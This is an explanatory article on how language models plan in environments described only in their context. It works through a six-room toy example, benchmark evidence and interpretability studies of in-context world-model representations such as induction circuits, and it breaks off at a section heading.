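# How language models plan in environments described only in their context

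## Environments, plans and the two places a language model keeps knowledge

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a large body of writing gives it stored knowledge of many games, cities and pieces of software, which it can use when someone asks for a chess move or a walking route. People also use models in settings that no training text described, such as a newly invented game or one firm's procedure for approving invoices. The model can get the details particular to such a setting only from the text it receives at the time. Researchers study how well models reach a goal from that text alone, and whether they do so by building a world model, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes as an internal simulator of an environment.

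### States, actions and plans

The basic vocabulary comes from automated planning, a branch of AI. An environment is a set of states, the actions possible in each state, and a transition rule, which gives the state that follows each action. A task adds a start state and at least one goal state. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) combines these five parts in a "state model" and illustrates it with a person, some keys and a front door. The person can be indoors or outdoors, with or without the keys, and the door can be locked or open, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The person starts indoors without the keys, behind a locked door, and the goal is to be outdoors with the keys.

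A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal, where each action is possible when its turn comes. In this environment, nobody can open the door without the keys, so "get the keys, open the door, leave" is a plan but "open the door, get the keys, leave" is not. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) defines a plan as optimal if no shorter one exists.

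*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that classical planning begins from one known state, whereas a policy gives an action for any state. An agent can therefore keep using a policy after a mistake. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a policy that maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. This version suits language models better because they often cannot see the state directly and have only that history to go on.

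Here is an environment small enough to hold in the head. It has six rooms and six doors:

```
blick --- wug ------ fep
           |          |
          dax        zib
           |          |
           +-- toma --+
```

The states are the rooms, and the actions in a room are the moves through its doors, so wug has three actions and blick has only one. Each door works in both directions, which makes twelve transitions. Suppose the start is dax and the goal is fep. Searching outwards from dax finds the shortest plan. One move reaches wug or toma. A second move reaches fep or blick from wug, or zib from toma. The search first reaches fep at the second move, so "go to wug, go to fep" is optimal. The route through toma and zib takes three moves.

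A policy for the same goal also has to cover the rooms this plan never visits, with moves from blick to wug, from toma to zib, and from zib to fep. If somebody locks the door between wug and fep while the traveller is in wug, the two-move plan no longer works, but anyone who has the whole layout can still find a route back through dax, toma and zib.

The rooms have nonsense names, such as "dax" and "wug", so that a model can't guess from the names which rooms adjoin, as it could with "kitchen" and "dining room".

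### Weights and context

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. (The term has nothing to do with the states of an environment, although a good deal of research asks whether hidden states come to record them.)

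Attention carries information between tokens. At each layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and mixes in the values of the tokens whose keys match best. So when "dax" appears in a question, attention can bring in information from the line of the prompt that mentioned a door between dax and wug. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

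This procedure can produce actions as well as prose. Suppose the text is a log in which observations and actions alternate. As Zhu points out, a model that continues the log after an observation predicts an action, which makes it a policy. When the same network continues the log after an action, it predicts what the environment will do. Zhu adds that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an unfamiliar action would lead to.

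The weights are the numbers that govern all these calculations. Training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text a model can read when it answers, including the prompt, past observations and its own earlier output. A model can keep knowledge in these two places. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses "parametric memory" for what the weights hold and "activation memory" for the keys and values the model stores as it reads.

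A language model has far more room per token for the text in its context than for the text it was trained on. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compared the two for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Spread over 15 trillion tokens of training text, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter version come to about 0.07 bits per token. The keys and values stored for the context take about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Storage space is a loose measure of knowledge, but the difference fits experience. A model that answers questions about a book from its weights will often be roughly right, and it does much better with the chapter in its context. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel that knowledge in the weights is a "hazy recollection" of the training text, while the context is more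 like working memory.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the context, with no change to the weights. The standard way to produce it is few-shot demonstration, which means placing solved examples in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might contain two mazes with their solutions, then a third for the model to solve. The effect disappears when the examples are removed. How it works inside the network is only partly understood. Karpathy has suggested, as a guess, that the layers may run something like a small learning procedure of their own. The weights still matter a great deal because they hold general knowledge, such as what a door is and how to trace a route, while the context supplies the details of the environment.

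A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model's output becomes part of its context, so the model can write "from dax: wug, toma" and use that line when it writes the next one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering.

Information can be moved from the context into the weights, so the two places are not completely separate. In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this through temporary changes to the weights, so that the model does not have to reread a long context. They warn that the model may then fail to use the information as context, because it is mixed in with everything else stored in the weights. To address this, they label each stored context so that the model can recite it on request, then explicitly prompt the model to use what it has recited.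 Where information is stored therefore affects how a model uses it, even when the information is the same.

### Three ways to describe six rooms

A model can learn about the six-room environment from stated rules, from the record of a walk, or by exploring it and getting feedback. The three leave the model with different amounts of work.

Stated rules give the model the most information. The prompt lists the six doors, in plain English or in a formal planning notation such as PDDL, and asks for the shortest route from dax to fep. It contains every fact the model needs, but no line mentions both dax and fep, so the model still has to search for the route by joining "dax–wug" to "wug–fep" and checking that nothing shorter exists.

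Now suppose the prompt contains only this record of somebody's walk: dax, toma, zib, fep, wug, blick, wug, dax. The walk passes through all six doors, but the record doesn't state that there are six or that they are doors. A model that just repeats what followed "dax" last time will produce toma, zib, fep, which reaches fep in three moves. The two-move route, from dax through wug to fep, appears in the record only in reverse, as a move from fep to wug and a later one from wug to dax. To find it, the model has to infer that doors work both ways, and the only direct evidence for that is the trip from wug to blick and back. If the record ended one step earlier, it would contain no evidence of the door between wug and dax, and the best route it supported would take three moves.

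When the model has to explore, it starts in dax and sees only what the surrounding software reports, perhaps the name of the current room and its exits. It has to choose which facts to collect as well as how to use them. If it tries toma first and keeps going, it reaches fep in three moves and may never find out that wug was quicker. A wrong turn here wastes a move or two, but learning by trial and error is much riskier in an environment where some actions, like deleting a file, cannot be undone.

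Engineers drew much the same distinctions long before language models. Zhu separates problems where the transition rule is known, and planning is the main difficulty, from problems where the rule is unknown and must be learned from recorded trajectories or interaction. Classical methods for unknown rules fit a model's parameters to data, often over many trials. A language model with fixed weights has to do something equivalent within its context.

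There is some evidence that working out a rule is harder for models than applying one. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 expert-written contexts full of invented or obscure material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The one model tested without the contexts solved under 1% of the tasks, so its weights alone were almost no help. Given the contexts, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, but only 11.8% of those that required discovering laws from data or reasoning within a simulated environment. Those models are now well out of date, so the gap between the two averages is more interesting than the scores themselves. Part of the gap may be due to length, since the contexts in the harder category averaged about 16,700 tokens, against 10,400 overall.

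### Chess, city streets and private codebases

Chess and the streets of Paris are environments in the same sense as the six rooms, but game records, maps and guidebooks describe them at length, so a model may have much of what it needs in its weights before it reads a prompt. If it gives good directions from the Louvre to the Panthéon, that is little evidence of what it could do with dax and wug.

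*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) measured how far models' chess skill depends on familiarity with the position. It used 500 positions that are common in expert games, 500 that arise after ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces scattered on random squares. Play got worse from each set to the next. On the scattered positions, models with little or no reasoning did no better than a player choosing legal moves at random. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because an illegal move counted as the worst possible blunder and the random player never made one. The increase in illegal moves is more informative. They rose sharply as positions became less familiar, although the rules are the same in every position. Reasoning helped, and the newest model in the study dates from February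 2026, so the play of current systems may well decline less on unfamiliar positions.

*Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested models on city navigation, with intersections as states and street segments as actions. The models saw only photographs taken at each intersection. They did poorly with ordinary prompting, but improved substantially when the prompt told them to write down the destination's location, their own estimated position and the walking directions between the two. They could then find their way through New York without a map. Writing the route down copied knowledge from the weights into the context, where later steps could use it.

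Even so, finding routes in a city is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes networks trained on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The networks planned routes well, but the street map reconstructed from them looked little like the real one, and their planning failed when detours came up.

For a language model, public software is more like Paris than the six rooms, because the model's training data may include the code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model in its test could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for at least some of the tasks. Newer models also reproduce public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026),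 which tests models on building whole codebases from a specification, measured the share of 12-token stretches in their code that also occur in the public original. This share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks for each of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but never reached half for eight other models.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects behind SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting some passages, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. The share of bugs that four models fixed fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, mostly because of the new names. In the two models whose behaviour they broke down, more than 80% of the extra actions taken on the disguised code were exploration. One repair in Django, a popular web framework, took 37 actions in the original code and 217 in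 the disguised version, although the agent arrived at the same fix both times.

I would attribute most of the drop to lost familiarity, though the disguise could also make the code harder for anybody to follow, since it replaces a helpful name like "QuerySet" with a misleading one like "LedgerSuite". Chen and colleagues partly address this concern by testing one model on 110 bug reports from after its release. The disguise left the model's success rate at 17.27% and increased its number of actions by only 8%, compared with 76% on the older set. However, this test used a single small model that failed most of the tasks with or without the disguise, so it could have missed a modest effect.

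An agent that starts work in a company's private codebase is in the disguised condition. It may know Python and web frameworks well, but no public text contains the names of internal services, the order in which they have to restart or the person who approves a change. It has to read these in documentation, infer them from logs or find them out by trying. Knowledge stored in the weights can also cause mistakes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training. An agent could read that this firm restarts the database last and still restart it first, as most public guides advise. A good score on famous open-source projects is little help in predicting such mistakes.

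## What counts as a world model built in context

Suppose a language model reads the record of a walk through the six rooms and then gives the shortest route from dax to fep. Whether it has built a world model depends on the definition, and a network could satisfy one definition but not another. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, the term usually has a narrower meaning, a predictor that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Researchers who look inside networks often require only a representation of the current state.

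### From lookup table to simulator

In *Language Models as World Models*, a recorded lecture, Andreas (2024) treats being a model as a matter of degree. He grades models by the questions a user can answer with them and by how much work that takes. For the solar system, a printed map lets anyone compare Saturn's distance from the sun with Mercury's. An orrery, a mechanical model, also shows the planets' positions at later dates, but someone has to set it up and turn its crank. Working out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places requires a full physical simulation, which takes much more effort to set up and run. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell summarises the same scheme in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, and puts at the bottom of the scale a static lookup table of memorised answers to a fixed set of questions.

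The same scale applies to the six rooms. A lookup table would hold finished routes, such as "dax to fep: wug, fep", and would be useless for any pair of rooms it left out. A map would hold the six doors and cover every pair of rooms, but someone would still have to search it for a route. The equivalent of an orrery would take a room and a move and give the next room, so a user could find where a series of moves ends. A simulator would also handle new rules, such as every door locking behind the traveller.

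Andreas placed the language models of 2024 between maps and orreries, and thought they could move up the scale when they had tools or could write out intermediate work. Mitchell questions the whole scale because maps and orreries are tools for a user, and researchers understand little about what acts as the user inside a network.

### Encoding and use

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experimenters can test. A world (here, the rooms and the traveller) gives rise to a text (the record of the walk), and the network turns the text into hidden states on its way to an output. The hidden states contain a world model M if two simple functions, φ and g, agree at least approximately:

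```
φ(world) = g(hidden states)      where both results lie in M
```

In the six-room example, M could be a list of the pairs of rooms that adjoin. The function φ computes that list from the real floor plan, and g computes it from the hidden states. In practice g is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train. It has to be simple because a complicated probe could compute the layout itself, so its success would be poor evidence about the network.

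Some cases that fit this definition are trivial, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none can compute it from the output. The "learned" condition is hard to meet for maps built in context. A prompt that lists the six doors already contains the layout. Even a record of a walk names adjoining rooms one after another, so counting which names appear next to each other nearly recovers the map.

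A world model is "causal" if it also helps determine some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Radford's team made the network write favourable or hostile text by holding that neuron at different values. Changing a network's internal activity in this way is called an intervention.

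Accurate prediction is not enough to meet this definition. Li and colleagues would not call a table of move sequences a model of tic-tac-toe, even if a program could use it to predict every board. Their definition also doesn't require the ability to work out what an action would do, so a network could contain a world model in their sense and still be very bad at planning. They expect some networks to rely partly on a world model and partly on brittle shortcuts.

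A probe may find a map that has no effect on the answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "deployable" in a context if it causally affects the model's response to that context, and "inert" if it does not. A representation is "flexibly deployable" if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. A model's hidden states might come to reflect the layout of a set of rooms as it reads a walk through them, which helps it predict the next room. If the model does not use that layout when asked which rooms are two doors from the room called blick, the map is deployable for continuing the walk and inert for the question. In the paper's experiments on open-weight models, maps of this sort were largely inert.

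Lepori and colleagues reserve the term "in-context world model" for the flexible kind. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, similarly ask a model to infer a world from observations and then perform a different task in it. To test whether the model uses its map of that world, they erase the part of the hidden states that carries the map. Erasing any part might damage the network, so they compare the effect with that of erasing an unrelated part of the same size.

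For planning, a useful definition of an in-context world model is a representation of an environment that a language model builds from context alone and uses to answer questions or choose actions it was not shown. The representation has to include what actions lead to.

### Detours, shortcuts and moved goals

Psychologists had to study rats' mental maps from behaviour alone. Edward Tolman trained rats to reach food along one path, then blocked it and opened many others that fanned out in different directions. The rats took a path that pointed towards the food. WVAS (2013), a radio station, explains that rats with a map should do this, whereas rats that had only learned which movements brought food should have taken a path close to the old one.

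The experiment became a classic, but the later evidence is mixed. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticises textbooks for omitting the follow-up studies, and cites researchers who have abandoned the idea that mammals form cognitive maps. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman was continuing a debate among behaviourists, and that later readers misread his 1948 paper as a turn towards inner representations. These disputes don't undermine the logic of the test, which is to change the problem so that a map and a habit lead to different choices.

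In a detour test for the six rooms, the prompt contains the record dax, wug, fep, zib, toma, dax, wug, blick, wug and the rule that doors work both ways. The door between wug and fep then closes, and someone asks for the way from dax to fep. A model with a map answers dax, toma, zib, fep, a route that appears in the record only in reverse. A store of past routes contains only dax, wug, fep, which is now blocked. Copying whatever followed "dax" also fails, because wug followed it both times.

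The choice of record matters because the walk in the previous section began with dax, toma, zib, fep, so a model could pass the same detour test by repeating those four words. That walk suits a shortcut test, which asks for a better route than any the traveller took. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) tested language models this way on ten layouts, choosing each walk so that it left a shortcut to discover.

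Changing the reward can also show whether a model is using a map or a habit. Suppose all the doors are open again, the prize moves to toma, and the traveller starts in wug. The new record contains a three-move route through fep and zib, which a model could follow out of habit, but it would need a map to find the two-move route through dax.

### Good directions without a good map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measurements. Sequence compression concerns different histories that end in the same state. "Dax, wug, fep" and "dax, toma, zib, fep" both end in fep, so a network that has the map should accept exactly the same continuations after each. Sequence distinction concerns histories that end in different states, where some continuation must be possible after one but not the other.

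One further move may not be enough to reveal a difference. If the traveller moves by compass directions, dax and zib look alike, since each has doors to the north and south. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them is "north, east", which leads from dax through wug to fep. It is impossible from zib, because going north leads to fep, which has no door to the east.

A network can score well on tests that check only the next move without having a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

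In the taxi study mentioned earlier, the networks were trained from scratch on routes between 4,580 intersections, so any map had to be in their weights. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered, and one from random wandering. The table gives their scores out of 1.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
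|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the network's continuations reflect. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections, but it rarely treated two ways of reaching the same place as equivalent. To force detours, the researchers replaced some of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The network trained on random wandering still completed 97% of its routes even when random turns replaced half of its own.

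A network with a perfect map might still make occasional errors. To check whether such errors could explain the result, Vafa and colleagues added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the wandering network made them. The street map they rebuilt from those directions was far closer to the real one than the map rebuilt from the network's directions. A better objection to the compression score is that it counts a continuation as accepted if the network gives each turn more than a 1% probability, so it can penalise a network for turns it would almost never take.

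The taxi result is now mainly of historical interest, because *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reached a compression score of 0.71 on Manhattan taxi rides by changing the training objective. Neither study shows what a language model can build from a prompt. Vafa and colleagues came closer with a puzzle in which statements in the prompt determine who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4, a leading model of the time, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. GPT-4 is old, but the gap between its puzzle-solving and its compression score is a good reason to require more than correct answers as evidence of a world model.

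### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently broad competence requires a world model. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition rule, which gives the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and a rule that never changes. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and must always see the current state. It is a policy that receives a history and a goal and picks one definite action. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach wug, then toma", or a choice between such sequences. On every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then, for any n above 1, anyone who can observe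 the agent's choices can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most:

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose the door between wug and fep sticks and opens only half the time. Over a series of attempts, the agent may aim to get through at most r times or more than r times. If r is low, a competent agent aims for "more than r". As r rises, it switches to "at most r", and the value of r at which it switches shows roughly how often the door opens. With δ = 0.1, the bound on the error in this estimate is about 0.11 at n = 51 and about 0.05 at n = 201. In the original six rooms, where every door always works, P is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero.

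This argument depends on long goals. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its next action even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the first theorem's assumption, but the average error in the estimated transition probabilities was low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

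The theorem is about what information an agent contains, and Richens and colleagues state that it does not establish that the agent uses a world model to plan. It also does not show where the world model is. In an agent built on a language model, the information could be in the weights, the context or the surrounding software, since the policy includes all three. The theorem applies equally to an agent trained for years in the six rooms and to one that has just read about them. It requires far more than the usual test, which sets a few goals and counts successes. The proof needs only a particular family of either-or goals, but few benchmarks include anything like it. The theorem covers only fully observed environments, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially observed ones.

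### From good plans to a world model

The case for an in-context world model usually starts from success at planning. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The model makes good plans in some environment, and the facts those plans depend on were not in its weights.
2. It could not have found the plans by copying moves from its context or by ruling out the alternatives.
3. Success of this kind requires a representation of what actions lead to.
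4. The model uses that representation when it chooses its actions.

Premise 1 is in doubt if the model could be recalling the environment from training. Meaningless names make this less likely, but a model may still recognise a familiar puzzle by its structure. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which a language model received only sequences of actions and observations from seven small environments, without names, descriptions or rewards. The model worked out the structure of all seven, including that the agent could see only part of the scene. This is good evidence that the model could extract structure from a record, but it does not fully exclude recall, because one environment was Minesweeper and five came from MiniGrid, a widely used set of grid worlds.

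Premise 2 is easy to overlook. When Lepori and colleagues asked models to apply a rule that moved one step across a map, picking at random among moves already seen in the walk would have scored about 50% on a line of states and 30% on a grid. A model that may be copying should be compared with those figures rather than with zero. Copying a move doesn't work for a two-step rule, because the walk never shows the required jump as a single move. Matsutani and colleagues point out a related problem with solved examples that reuse the same layout and names. A model might copy an answer from one example to the next or rule out answers used in earlier examples.

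Elimination is a particular problem in small environments. In the detour test, the software might list the open doors in each room. A traveller with no map who picks doors at random and never turns back would then pass half the time, because they would have an even chance of going from dax to toma, and from there the only way on is through zib to fep.

One objection to premise 3 is that a policy may not need a model. The earlier policy for reaching fep, with one move for each room, works perfectly but is useless for reaching blick. An even cruder policy, always taking the door the agent has used least, also reaches fep eventually. Premise 3 is therefore false for an agent tested on one goal. The Richens theorem resolves this objection only for agents that do well across a wide range of goals.

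Premise 4 does not follow from the others, because the plan may not depend on the map that a probe finds. Conversely, a bad plan does not prove that there is no world model. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* reports a return of 0.049 in a four-room grid world, against a best possible 0.639, even though most of the models the system had written matched the true environment exactly. The system was weak at keeping track of the state and at searching for a plan within a limited budget.

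### Tests for a convincing case

A convincing case needs behavioural tests that exclude recall, copying, elimination and a fixed policy, and then evidence that the model uses what it has encoded:

- **Remove the context, then change it.** Without the record, success should fall to the level of guessing. If a second record uses the same names for a different layout, the answers should follow the new layout.
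- **Ask for routes that the record does not contain.** The required sequence should appear nowhere in the context, and researchers should report what a copying strategy would score.
- **Use environments with many plausible wrong turns.** The score to beat is that of a traveller who avoids closed doors and never turns back. Plans should also be close to the shortest length, so that aimless exploration earns little.
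- **Change the problem after the model has read the record.** The same reading should support detours, shortcuts and new goals from several starting rooms. Two different records of the same rooms should lead to the same answers.
- **Edit the map and watch the plan.** If researchers alter the hidden states so that the door between wug and fep disappears from the encoded map, the model should reroute through toma. An unrelated edit of the same size should leave the route alone.

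Richens and colleagues think that interventions risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edited map comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model. But the edit can fail, because a model that doesn't use the map will keep sending the traveller through the door that the edit removed.

Outside researchers cannot edit the hidden states of a model whose weights are private. If the model writes a map in its chain of thought, they may still be able to change one door in that map, let the model continue, and see whether its next moves follow the change.

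## Whether hidden states come to encode a map

An experiment with sixteen words has become the standard evidence that a language model can form a map of an unfamiliar environment while reading about it. Several researchers have reproduced the basic result but disagree about whether the model uses the map to choose its next word or the map is a side effect of copying.

### Sixteen words on a grid

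In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed sixteen everyday words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. Each word was connected to the words directly above, below and beside it, for a total of 24 edges. A random walk along these edges produced a string like "apple bird milk sand sun", which was the only input the model received. Its task was to continue the string with a word adjacent to the last one. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Its training had covered all the words but gave no information about which ones were adjacent on the grid.

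To look for a map, the researchers took the hidden states after layer 26 of the model's 32 layers and averaged them for each of the sixteen words, using the word's occurrences in the latest 50 tokens. Each average is a list of 4,096 numbers. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages differ most, then plotted each word along the first two. As the context grew from 200 to 400 to 1,400 tokens, the points came to resemble the grid, though the outer words were squeezed together.

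A ring of ten fruits and vegetables gave a similar result. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" lay close together, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. With the days of the week in a scrambled order, the first two components kept the calendar order and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions still came to follow the new ring.

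A plot can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy, which is low when adjoining words have similar hidden states:

```
E = Σ A(i,j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²      summed over all words i and j
```

Here h(i) is the average hidden state for word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are adjacent and 0 otherwise. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so it counts every edge twice.

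Suppose three rooms are in a row, dax–wug–fep, and each hidden state is a single number. If dax is 1, wug is 5 and fep is 2, the two edges contribute 4² and 3², and the energy is 2 × (16 + 9) = 50. If the numbers change to 1, 2 and 3, the energy falls to 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The energy would be zero if all three rooms had the same number, but then there would be no map. To rule out this case, Park and colleagues repeated the measurement after rescaling the hidden states and got similar but noisier curves.

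Park and colleagues defined accuracy as the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. If a word has three neighbours and the model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, its accuracy at that step is 0.9. As the walk got longer, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They concluded that the model learns the structure first, and that this reorganisation allows it to make valid predictions.

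They did consider copying as an alternative, using as a baseline a copier that is always right about a word it has seen before and always wrong about a new one. With n words and l tokens of context, its accuracy is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, which for a 25-word grid is already 0.87 after 50 tokens. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster. A copier that needed to see a word twice didn't fit either. This rules out a perfect copier, but a real copying mechanism could be unreliable after one example and improve as the same pairs recur.

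Larger grids delayed the steep rise. Park and colleagues compare this to percolation, in which scattered links suddenly join into one connected network, though they call the analogy loose. A larger grid would also slow down a model that only copied pairs from its context, because each pair recurs less often.

### How copying could draw the grid

A language model can continue these walks without any map. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, attributes the results to a mechanism familiar from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Each layer of a language model runs several attention operations in parallel, known as heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them in total. An induction circuit combines two kinds:

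1. A previous-token head passes information from each token to the next one. When the walk goes from "apple" to "bird", the hidden state for "bird" then records that "apple" came before it.
2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head attends to the tokens that followed "apple" earlier, in this case "bird", and makes "bird" a more likely prediction.

Any word that has followed "apple" in the walk is next to it on the grid, so predicting one of those words after "apple" is always valid. After enough visits to "apple", the context contains all its neighbours, and the circuit can spread probability among them.

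Arditi tested this by ablation, which means setting the output of certain heads to zero. To choose them, he gave the model a random string of tokens twice in a row and measured where each head attended. The table shows accuracy late in the walk.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
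| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Guessing at random among the sixteen words would score about 0.19. Without the top induction heads, accuracy was lower but kept rising as the walk went on, so either weaker induction heads or some other mechanism was still learning. Accuracy levelled off without the top previous-token heads.

Plots of the hidden states still showed the grid after 32 induction heads were removed, although accuracy had fallen to 0.40. A grid in the hidden states is therefore not enough for good predictions, though someone who thinks the model uses a map could reply that the removed heads were the ones that read it. Removing 32 previous-token heads broke up the grid as well. This fits both the induction account and the map account, because these heads form the first half of the induction circuit and may also build the map.

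Arditi's explanation of the grid is that previous-token heads mix something of each word's predecessor into its hidden state. In a random walk the predecessor is always a neighbour, and over many visits each neighbour takes its turn about equally often. The average hidden state for "apple" then contains "apple" plus a blend of the words around it. To check whether this is enough, he gave each of the sixteen words a random list of 4,096 numbers and mixed them once:

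```
new list for a word = its own list + the average of its neighbours' lists
```

The plot showed a shapeless cloud before the mixing and a clear four-by-four grid afterwards, because mixing makes the lists of nearby words more similar. Two random lists of this length have a cosine similarity close to 0, on a scale where identical lists score 1. When two words in the middle of the grid are adjacent, mixing adds a quarter of each word's list to the other's, which raises their similarity to about 0.4. Two middle words that touch only at a corner share two neighbours and score about 0.1. Words that are neither adjacent nor share a neighbour stay near 0. Similarity therefore falls with distance on the grid, even though the procedure never calculates distances.

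Hidden states from single steps fit this picture. When the walk has just gone from "plane" to "math", the hidden state tends to lie between the averages for those two words.

Arditi acknowledges several limits. A real head transforms the information it passes on, whereas the toy model just adds it, and a real network has many heads and layers. He studied only the four-by-four grid, where copying pairs is enough. He also can't explain why the grid appears so late, given that previous-token heads work from the start of the walk. Park and colleagues averaged over the same 50-token window at 200 tokens as at 1,400, so a larger sample doesn't explain the delay. The abstract in the conference listing claims that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance, which is a stronger claim than the post makes and more than the ablations show.

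In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a theory that may explain the delay. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original experiment. In their simplified network, attention repeatedly averages each word's hidden state with those of its neighbours from anywhere in the context. As the walk gets longer, the hidden states for each word approach a fixed value. From layer to layer, the averaging reduces sharp differences between adjoining words faster than broad differences between one side of the grid and the other, and the differences that remain form a map of the grid.

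The same process explains why the energy falls but never reaches zero. Park and colleagues had suggested that the model in effect searches for the lowest-energy arrangement, but Yang and colleagues argue that falling energy is only a consequence of the averaging. Their theory assumes certain attention patterns without explaining how training produces them, but those patterns cover more than 70% of the attention connections in the real model.

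Yang and colleagues also predicted that the model would filter out mistakes in the walk. They replaced 1% of the steps with jumps to a random word, and with a long enough context the model's output no longer contained such jumps. But a model that mainly copied frequent word pairs from its context would also leave them out, because in 100 visits to a word, about one would lead to a random jump, while each true neighbour would follow about 25 times or more.

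Most of these results come from one small model. Park and colleagues found similar grids and energy curves in four other Llama and Gemma models, but the balance between mechanisms could differ in other models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary language model with two whose training duplicated or reused layers. Those two relied more heavily on induction heads.

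### Moving and deleting the map

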